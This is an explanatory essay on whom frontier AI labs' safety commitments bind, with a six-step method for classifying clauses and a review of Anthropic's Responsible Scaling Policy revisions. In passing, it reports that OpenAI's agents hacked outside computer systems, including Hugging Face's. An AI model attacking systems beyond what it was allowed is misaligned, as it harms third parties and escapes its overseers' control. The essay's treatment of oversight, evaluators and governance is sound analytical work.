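# Whom AI labs' safety commitments bind: telling limits a lab sets itself from limits it asks of others

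## What does it mean for a safety commitment to bind the lab or to bind others?

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, these companies have published more and more about how they intend to keep their models from causing severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. People tend to call all of these statements "safety commitments", but they differ in whom they limit. Some limit the lab itself, such as a promise to withhold a model until certain safeguards work. Others ask a legislature for new rules, which don't yet bind the lab and may mostly restrict someone else. Still others, such as a stated belief that AI should benefit everyone, limit nobody because they don't commit the lab to any particular action.

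A long document usually mixes limits a lab sets itself with limits it asks of others, such as its competitors. It is therefore more useful to ask whom each clause binds than whether the whole document binds its author. A clause here means one separable promise, request or statement.

### The documents

A scaling policy, or frontier safety framework, is a lab's published account of the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework. The lab writes the policy and can change it, and unless the law requires otherwise, it also judges its own compliance.

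In a joint pledge, several companies sign the same text, usually with a government as host. No signatory controls the wording alone, and each can see who else has signed.

Labs also write to governments to recommend policies such as laws, subsidies and export rules. In early 2025, several of them sent proposals to the Trump administration while it prepared its AI Action Plan. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the finished plan of July 2025 as calling for "examining and removing onerous regulations". Labs write these submissions largely because governments have the power to bind other people.

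### The if-then form

Most scaling policies rest on conditional commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In this form, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development if it needs more time to build them.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The capability threshold is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The ideal test would compare novices who have the model with a control group that lacks it, but nobody can run an experiment in which success means releasing a weapon. Developers therefore use easier tasks, such as questions about chemistry and biology, and reason that a model that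 fails those would also fail the ideal test. They can also leave a margin by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near. The safeguards must reliably stop even determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and must make it very unlikely that thieves obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, thieves could remove the model's restrictions. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model, or even store it.

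The trigger of such a commitment is the event or finding that brings it into force. Karnofsky thought the if-then form was a good compromise because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who never expect them could accept the same text. The first group would expect real safeguards to follow, while the second would expect little more than some testing. A company can adopt an if-then rule voluntarily, or a regulator could impose one. Not every policy has the whole structure. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

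### How the commitments developed

The first big pledge came in July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Anthropic published the first scaling policy the same month.

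At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised one another and the host governments that they would each publish a scaling policy setting limits for themselves. Four more companies joined later. The second wave of scaling policies grew partly out of this joint pledge.

Lawmakers took up the idea in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its models, including how it assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. A lab covered by the law still writes its own framework, but it now has a legal duty to follow it. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

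In December 2025, US President Trump signed an order against what his administration saw as a costly patchwork of state AI laws. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the agreement created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted that the text mentions no consequences for a company that fails to keep it.

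### Four kinds of commitment

Political theorists had a version of this distinction long before it was applied to AI labs. In *Institutional commitments and democracy*, Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) separated reflexive commitments, in which you commit yourself, from transitive ones, in which you commit someone else. He added that a rule can easily look reflexive when it is actually transitive.

Suppose a religious government writes a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution. It has tied itself to the rule, since repeal would now take a two-thirds majority and a referendum, but the rule only forbids opening a shop on Sundays, which the government had no plans to do. Sánchez-Cuenca calls this "a sheer exercise of authority". If a different government amends the constitution to forbid subsidies to public enterprises, it gives up something it could otherwise have done and would have been tempted to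 do. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, similarly asked whether legislatures that write constitutions bind themselves or bind others to enlarge their own freedom of action.

The same confusion can arise with AI. A lab can hold to a position firmly and publicly for years without being restrained by it, if the whole burden falls on other people.

It helps to sort labs' commitments into four classes instead of two, because so much depends on what competitors do. A self-binding commitment requires the lab that wrote it to act differently than it otherwise would, whatever others do. An invented example is "We will not release a model that can talk a novice through making a nerve agent until outside testers have spent a month trying to extract that help and failed." The trigger here is a fact about the lab's own model, not about its competitors.

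A rival-conditional commitment limits the lab only if its competitors meet some condition: "We will hold back such a model for as long as every other frontier lab holds back its own." A single release by a competitor frees the lab. A lab can have good reason to set such a condition. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what the labs do about safety, argued that some measures would be good if every frontier lab took them but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. It wanted labs to commit to these measures on condition that the others do too, and to explain how they could get assurance of that. The explanation matters because the promise may never take effect if nobody can check whether the condition has been met.

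A mutual commitment is a clause that several companies accept together and that limits each of them, such as "Each of the undersigned will let an outside auditor test its models before release." Unless the text provides otherwise, a signatory must still allow the audit if another signatory skips its own.

Finally, an other-binding commitment is a clause whose limits or burdens fall mainly on rivals, governments or users rather than on the lab proposing it. One example is "The government should ban the sale of advanced AI chips to labs in hostile countries." Such a proposal might be excellent policy, and its proposers might be sincere, since the label describes only whom the clause burdens. A law that would cover every lab, including the one asking for it, is harder to classify, because whether it binds that lab depends on what the lab would have done without it.

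### Why a limit differs from a revocable promise

A company can benefit from voluntarily giving up options, and the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would still come out ahead at $18,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $17,000, he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, leaving him $2,000 worse off than if he had walked away, and he would lose even more at a higher price. He would therefore refuse to pay more than $16,000, and a seller who can see the bet has to take the offer or lose the sale.

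Schelling's remarks on promises fit a lab that publishes a safety policy more closely, because such a lab usually has no seller to bargain down. He observed that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. The right is useful because a firm that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, since no one could rely on its word. If the parallel holds, a lab that could bind itself might obtain things that an unbound lab cannot, such as restraint from a rival that would otherwise fear being left behind.

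All of this depends on the commitment being hard to undo. Schelling noted that the seller in his example could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A lab can often release itself from its own policy without going to a third party. Thomas Hobbes described this problem in 1651, in the chapter of *Leviathan* entitled *Of Civil Laws*. He argued that because "he that can bind, can release", a sovereign who makes the laws and can repeal them when he pleases was free of them all along.

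All twelve policies METR compared contain provisions for updating them. The labs have a decent reason for this, because the science of testing models is young and a rule from 2023 may turn out to be silly. Still, if a lab can revoke a promise without penalty, outsiders can learn little from it beyond the lab's present intentions. When keeping the promise goes against the lab's interests, the lab will face the same incentives as if it had promised nothing. AI Lab Watch has similarly asked labs to distinguish their plans from binding commitments.

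Self-imposed rules can hold despite Hobbes's argument. Sánchez-Cuenca accepted that people can always override rules, even constitutions, but he described two ways to make a commitment credible: removing an option, or leaving it open and attaching a penalty to it. The second is more realistic for a company, and its strength depends on how large the penalty is and who can impose it. One commitment that failed was the law the US Congress passed in 1985 to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress exempted some crucial programmes and loosened the schedule in 1987, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

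A promise can be too vague to bind anyone, even if it is never formally repealed. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. Schelling noted that it had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Outsiders have much the same difficulty checking a lab that promises "appropriate" safeguards and decides for itself what is appropriate.

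### Who needs to know

A regulator deciding whether to legislate has to estimate how much the industry already restrains itself. A lab's requests for rules on others should not count towards that estimate, and promises that lapse when a competitor goes ahead should count only in part. The distinction also matters after a law like California's passes, because officials can enforce a definite limit in a lab's framework but not a statement of belief.

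Rivals read the same clauses for what they imply about the competition. If a lab has truly bound itself, it may pause development at some threshold, and a rival can use that time to overtake it or can pause too. A clause that is conditional on rivals' conduct is closer to an offer, because rivals can determine whether the restraint holds. Such offers fail when the parties distrust each other. Schelling described two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, which tempts whoever pays second to keep the money. His remedy was to split the sum into small instalments, so that neither party risks more than one instalment at a time. Labs that distrust each other could presumably begin with small steps too.

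Employees may have to invoke these texts within their own lab. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An employee who raises such a warning can do more with a clause that obliges the lab to stop than with the lab's published advice to Congress.

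Investors have the most obvious interest in this distinction, since a clause that binds only the lab could leave a finished and expensive model unreleased while competitors sell theirs. An industry-wide rule would hold competitors back too. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anyone valuing either company's shares has to judge whether its promises would ever delay a product.

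## How can a reader tell whom a commitment constrains?

Labs rarely say whom each clause binds, and the wording is a poor guide. A lab may not have to change anything to keep a promise that begins "we will", but rules it proposes for "all developers" may restrict it considerably. To tell whom a commitment constrains, a reader needs to read the text and know what the lab and its competitors were doing anyway.

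The six-step method below is original to this reference, though several of its parts come from elsewhere. Its conditional sentences follow Karnofsky's if-then commitments, and its distinction between binding yourself and binding others comes from Sánchez-Cuenca. Researchers who scored the labs' pledges had already split long texts into small pieces. The comparison of burdens uses an idea from economics, that a firm can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens competitors more. The way of estimating how strongly a commitment constrains, the cut-offs between classes and the order of the steps are new.

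1. Split the document into clauses and rewrite each one as "actor A will do X if T, unless W". T is the trigger and W is the escape clause, the wording that lets the actor out.
2. Name who must act.
3. Estimate the bite: how far the clause moves each actor from what it would have done without it.
4. Compare the cost to the author with the cost to rivals, as a share of revenue or as weeks of delay.
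5. Record who judges whether the trigger has occurred, and who can waive or amend the clause.
6. Assign a class: self-binding, rival-conditional, mutual, other-binding, or "binds nobody".

### Splitting the text and finding the actor

A hypothetical lab policy might read, "We are committed to rigorous testing, will pause deployment where appropriate, and urge governments to require the same of all developers." Splitting this sentence into its three clauses makes clear who must act on each. The first commits the lab to rigorous testing, without conditions or exceptions. The second commits the lab to pausing deployment, but only if the lab itself thinks a pause is appropriate. The third urges governments to require all developers to do both, so acting on it is up to governments.

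The trigger matters because a small change in its wording can exempt a company entirely. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records such a change in the 2023 pledges. The July signatories made promises about models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. For companies that joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a lab behind the frontier could keep releasing better models without ever reaching the trigger, whereas the September wording covers each model that improves on the lab's previous best.

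Some sentences name no actor. "Advanced models should undergo independent review before release" could oblige developers, regulators or nobody. The coder (the person applying the method) should consider each plausible actor and leave a blank if the text doesn't make clear which one is meant. A limit can also burden someone other than the actor it obliges. A ban on selling advanced chips abroad obliges chipmakers to refuse orders, but it also hurts the foreign labs that wanted the chips, so the coder lists both.

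### Estimating the bite and the cost

Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without its promise, so the coder has to estimate the promise's effect from the lab's earlier practice and from what comparable companies do without having promised anything. If a lab already gives outside testers four weeks with each model and now promises six, its earlier practice suggests that the promise adds about two weeks. But if comparable companies all give testers six weeks without having promised to, customers probably expect it, and the lab might well have moved to six anyway. In that case, the coder should record a range of "zero to two weeks", with the evidence beside it.

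The method measures financial costs as shares of annual revenue because dollar amounts are misleading when companies differ greatly in size. For a young company with almost no revenue, the money it has raised is a better denominator. The coder also reports delays in weeks, since a lab that releases its model two months late may permanently lose customers, which the financial figure can miss. The two measures stay separate because there is no agreed rate for converting weeks into dollars.

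### Recording who can let the lab off

A clause that looks strict on paper may constrain a lab little in practice if the lab decides when it applies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read twelve scaling policies and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. They also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The coder would record such a clause as "lab judges, lab waives, no notice". Other clauses might give the power to judge or to waive to a board, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a court.

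The coder then uses the earlier entries to assign the class. A clause binds nobody if it names no actor, requires nothing that anyone could check, constrains no one, or lets its author escape it without outsiders ever finding out. It is rival-conditional if the author's obligation starts or stops depending on what a competitor does. Otherwise the coder compares the clause's cost to the author with its cost to a typical rival. The clause is self-binding if the author's cost is at least three times the rival's on both measures, and other-binding if the reverse is true. If neither test is met, it is mutual, provided that several companies have accepted it or a law would impose it on all of them. When a clause falls on governments or users, whose burdens can't be expressed in terms of revenue, the coder asks only whether the author shares them.

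The factor of three is arbitrary. Another coder could use two or five, but should choose before reading the documents. The coder also writes "proposed" before the class of any request to a government, because the request limits nobody until someone enacts it.

### A testing rule and three companies

Suppose a lab asks Congress to bar every company from releasing a frontier model until independent testers have examined it for six weeks. The lab already does this. Its competitors, a large rival and a small entrant, use no outside testers. The numbers here are invented. Testing costs $15 million per model, and the paperwork to prove compliance costs another $2 million. The entrant also waits four weeks for a free slot, because the testers serve their bigger clients first.

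| | Proposing lab | Rival | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Models released per year | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside testing today | 6 weeks | none | none |
| Added cost per year | $4 million | $34 million | $17 million |
| Added cost as share of revenue | 0.02% | 0.68% | 34% |
| Added delay per model | 0 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |

The rule applies equally to every company, but the lab that wrote it pays only for paperwork and doesn't have to delay any releases. As a share of revenue, the rule costs the rival 34 times as much as it costs that lab, and it costs the entrant 1,700 times as much. On these figures the rule is other-binding in effect and should be labeled "proposed other-binding". It may still be a good rule, since six weeks of examining the rival's model might reveal a danger that nobody had looked for.

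If small firms were exempt, the entrant would pay nothing, but the rule would still burden the large rival just as much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly favoured exempting small companies that work behind the frontier, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

The class also depends on who proposes the rule. If the rival had sent Congress the same text, it would have been asking for a rule that made it lose six weeks per model while its main competitor lost none. A coder therefore has to consider who proposed a clause when classifying it, and can't reuse the label when another lab copies the wording.

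Critics have accused Anthropic of proposing rules that it already follows. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei wants the government to require the whole industry to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already has in place, and that he has consistently favoured only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Karpf was responding to a three-step plan that Amodei had published days before.

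### Sorting Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that they were advancing faster than the work of making them safe. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. He proposed "pacing", which meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and having outside evaluators confirm it. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training.

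The plan's first step, embedded evaluators, has two clauses with different actors. One is "Anthropic will give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, starting now." The other is "Governments will require other frontier companies to do the same."

Anthropic's own clause does constrain the company. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Anthropic had already gone somewhat further. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions several reviews of the company's risk reports that METR had carried out over the previous year. Standing access to the company goes beyond those reviews. Rivals' practice also suggests that the clause is a real constraint, because OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged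 to match the step only after Anthropic had announced it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that these fell short of employee-level access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

The expense is easier to state than any delay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the lab and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, and $200 million is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 0.2% for one that takes in $100 billion. An expected investment is also less binding than a promised one. Amodei described the evaluators' role as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess models and their training.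 None of these tasks delays a release by itself, though the evaluators may well find something that makes Anthropic wait.

Anthropic keeps some control over what outsiders learn. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that evaluators would have the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Karpf quoted a critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Even so, Anthropic could hardly end the evaluators' access without anyone noticing, so the clause passes the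 test for silent escape and is self-binding. The coder's note should add that Anthropic can amend the clause.

The request to governments is harder to classify. Taken alone, it is proposed other-binding, because Anthropic had already accepted the access and a legal requirement would add little to its burden. But if the coder always measures the added burden from just after the lab's own promise, any lab that volunteers first and then asks for a law will seem to burden only its rivals. It is sensible to code the two clauses separately and then together, using the day before the essay appeared as the baseline. Together they would limit every frontier lab, including Anthropic, so the package is proposed mutual. This somewhat weakens Karpf's charge in this case, since the access was new to Anthropic too.

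Karpf also objected that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that monitoring fails without legal force. This is an argument for the mandate he distrusts because of his first objection. He would resolve the tension by keeping the industry from shaping its own regulation, and he pointed to what the Federal Trade Commission could already do.

The starting date also matters because Anthropic signed the White House Accord at the end of September, and the accord committed it to some outside evaluation anyway. After that, Anthropic's separate promise constrained it further only to the extent that employee-like access went beyond what the accord required.

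Amodei called the next step "Democratic Coordination". Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The clause can be rewritten as "Every such company will keep to a shared limit if the companies agree on one, unless the law forbids it." Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. The clause is "proposed mutual" for now and would become a mutual commitment if the companies agreed. It is not rival-conditional, which would require a sentence such as "Anthropic will slow down if OpenAI and Google do."

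Comparing what each developer would give up raises a doubt about this step. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race when he wrote it. A speed limit that applies equally to everyone can preserve the leader's position, in which case the followers would lose their chance to catch up and the leader would lose less. Whether that would happen depends on the kind of limit. A cap on computing power would affect developers differently from a minimum interval between releases, and the September summary did not specify which to use.

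For such coordination, labs want, among other things, an exemption from antitrust law, which restrains competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the big AI companies' request for this exemption a ruse. A coder can record the exemption as a negative bite, since it leaves the labs freer than before. Whether it is worth granting depends on whether the agreement it permits would constrain the labs more than the exemption frees them.

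The last step, global coordination, falls on governments. The US and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, to the extent possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Nolan reported that this would start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This step is proposed other-binding, though a treaty that later limited the labs themselves would need to be reclassified. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restated the step as international coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The clause on export controls is more clearly other-binding, because such controls restrict what American firms may sell and what Chinese labs may buy.

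In the same November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would be drastic, but it depends on a change of mind inside the company. If the company's leaders lost that belief and carried on, outsiders would have no way to tell, so under the method the sentence binds nobody. This doesn't mean the remark is insincere, and Anthropic could turn it into a self-binding commitment by naming findings that would count as grounds for stopping.

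### How earlier schemes differ

Wang and colleagues had a related problem when they assessed whether companies had kept their promises to the White House. They divided eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and applied them to 16 companies. A company got a 1 if the researchers found evidence in its own public documents that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. They used no leaks or press reports. A zero could therefore mean that the company had broken its promise, or that it had kept the promise without publishing evidence.

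Their scheme measures documented fulfilment, which can differ sharply from bite. The White House text commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and one indicator awards a point for doing so. A company that had such a team for years before the pledge could earn the point without changing anything, so the commitment's bite under the six-step method would be close to zero. Wang and colleagues were aware of the gap and recommended that companies publish a report, for instance six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they had acted differently than they would have without it.

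Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the safety organisation SaferAI, used a larger scheme of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They cautioned that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that documents may not reflect practice. A high score shows that a policy contains much of what a careful industry would want, but not how much of that the company was already doing. A single clause that delays a profitable model could also constrain a lab more than dozens of well-drafted procedures.

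Both schemes tie each judgement to evidence, so the reader can check the coders' work. The six-step method should do the same by putting the quotation beside the estimate of bite. It can also use the SaferAI team's observation that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. When a commitment of this kind is rewritten, a competitor's model appears in the trigger or the escape clause, which makes the clause rival-conditional.

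*AI Safety Rhetoric*, a short note by Jooyeol Kim (2026), contrasts public commitments that create constraints others can later use against the speaker with commitments that work as a "blame shield". The second kind reassures critics and signals caution while leaving the company free to do as it likes. Kim thought that asking whether companies are sincere was a weak method and proposed treating their intentions as a black box. Readers can instead ask which arrangement of access the text makes normal, who bears the costs, whether anyone can later assign responsibility, and what becomes harder to reverse after the statement.

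The six-step method includes the black box as a class, and its entries for cost and waiver overlap with much of what Kim's questions cover. It leaves out "blame shield" because that term describes how a company uses a clause, and a company can use any sort of clause this way. A lab might deflect criticism with a vague promise, a demand for regulation, or even a real limit on some minor risk. Kim's final test is whether responsible-sounding claims "later became rules that also bind the company itself". This is a good test, but it can take years to apply, and a regulator who has to decide this month needs an estimate based on the text and the record so far.

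Kim also argued that public promises, even weak ones, are useful because people can invoke them later. A clause that binds nobody today may still give staff or journalists something to quote when they ask for a firmer one.

### Would two readers reach the same answer?

A method that depends on judgement is of little use if each reader gets a different result. The usual check is to have two people code the same clauses independently, with the same instructions and the same evidence, and then to measure their agreement. The raw percentage is too flattering, because coders who pick labels at random will sometimes match. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that corrects for this:

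κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of clauses on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 50 clauses, with these invented results:

| Class | Coder A | Coder B | Both chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-binding | 10 | 15 | 9 |
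| Rival-conditional | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Mutual | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Other-binding | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Binds nobody | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 37 |

The two coders agreed on 37 of 50 clauses, so pₒ is 0.74. Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying their shares for each class and adding the results. Coder A called 20% of clauses self-binding and coder B 30%, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The other classes give 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.16, so the total is 0.26. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 0.65. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, though these boundaries are no less arbitrary than the factor of three.

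Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates, as "binds nobody" might in a document full of general statements. If both coders gave that label to 90% of clauses and "self-binding" to the rest, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement rate of 82% would give a kappa of zero.

Calculating kappa for each step, as well as for the final class, would help show where coders disagree. They will probably agree more often about who must act than about whose behavior the clause would change. In the table, coder A found more other-binding clauses and coder B more self-binding ones, which would be expected if they disagreed about what the lab was already doing. More evidence of the lab's earlier practice might settle that disagreement, whereas disagreement about who must act would call for clearer instructions.

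### The baseline nobody can observe

The main objection to the method is that coders can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can share the same mistaken guess about what a lab would have done. A commitment's bite is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done without the commitment, and nobody can observe the second. The lab's own managers are best placed to describe it, but they gain if outsiders believe they gave up a lot to keep a promise. Carbon markets have had the same problem for years, since the seller of an offset has to show that the forest would otherwise have been cut down, and so has every reason to exaggerate the danger.

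Much of the method doesn't require knowing what a lab would have done without the commitment. Someone classifying a commitment can tell from its text who must act, what triggers it and, usually, who can waive it. Amodei's request for global coordination, for example, is directed at governments, whatever Anthropic would otherwise have done.

Where the baseline does matter, comparing labs over time can help estimate it. Suppose two labs each gave outside testers two weeks last year. One promises six weeks and keeps its word, while the other promises nothing and moves to three. The first lab added four weeks, but the second lab's extra week suggests that some of this increase would have happened anyway, so the promise's estimated effect is three weeks. This reasoning fails if the second lab moved because the first one did. Amodei hopes for this effect, which he calls a "race to the top", and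 Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's evaluators looks like an example. In that case, subtracting the second lab's extra week understates what the promise achieved, and three weeks is a low estimate. The second lab's conduct before the promise is a better guide to the baseline than its conduct afterwards.

A lab's earlier practice can also mislead. A lab that already tests for six weeks might cut this to two next year, when a competitor is about to release something better, and a rule that forbids the cut has a bite that the lab's record doesn't show. In the testing example, let *p* be the chance that the proposing lab would have made this cut. The rule's expected bite is then 4*p* weeks per model for that lab and six weeks for the rival. The rule is other-binding as long as *p* is no more than one half, because the rival's expected delay is then at least three times the proposing lab's.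 If the rival had an even chance of adopting six weeks of testing without the rule, the expected bite on the rival would fall to three weeks, and the rule would stop being other-binding once *p* passed one quarter.

Nobody can observe *p*, but people can argue about it using evidence such as whether the lab has shortened its tests before when a competitor was close. Anyone defending the lab against the label "other-binding" has to argue that the lab would quite probably have cut its own safety testing without the law.

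## Why did Anthropic separate its own plans from its advice to the industry?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier lab should do. Several of Anthropic's earlier promises are now only advice to the industry. The company says that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because less careful labs would carry on.

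### What the early versions promised

The first policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. If a model was about to reach a new level and Anthropic could not provide the matching safeguards, the company would pause development and deployment. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

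The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help stop it. The policy's second version, of October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

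This edit matters a good deal under the six-step method. A strict coder would call even the 2023 promise rival-conditional, since the reckless actor in its exception would be another developer. But that exception was so narrow that the promise would have bound Anthropic in almost any realistic race. After October 2024, ordinary competition could release Anthropic from the promise. The pause commitment was therefore clearly rival-conditional sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. The October 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, instead emphasised that the company was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

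### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes when it announced version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The policy had pushed the company to build better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, had proved affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

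Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the tests often left its models in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

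The higher safety levels might also be impossible for one company to reach. RAND, an American research institute, judged SL5, the highest of its security levels for model weights, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Another of Anthropic's reasons, Williams and Freund reported, was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

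Anthropic's main argument was about competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, argues that if one lab paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to regret it, though the policy concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

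### Sorting one row of the table

The new policy is built around a table whose three columns list a dangerous capability, Anthropic's plans for dealing with it, and recommendations for the whole industry. Its four rows cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research, especially AI research. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

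For known weapons, Anthropic's plans and its advice are nearly the same. It will maintain its ASL-3 protections or better, and it expects to meet the standard it recommends to everyone. Its plans and advice differ widely for automated research, so that row is a good example for telling the two apart.

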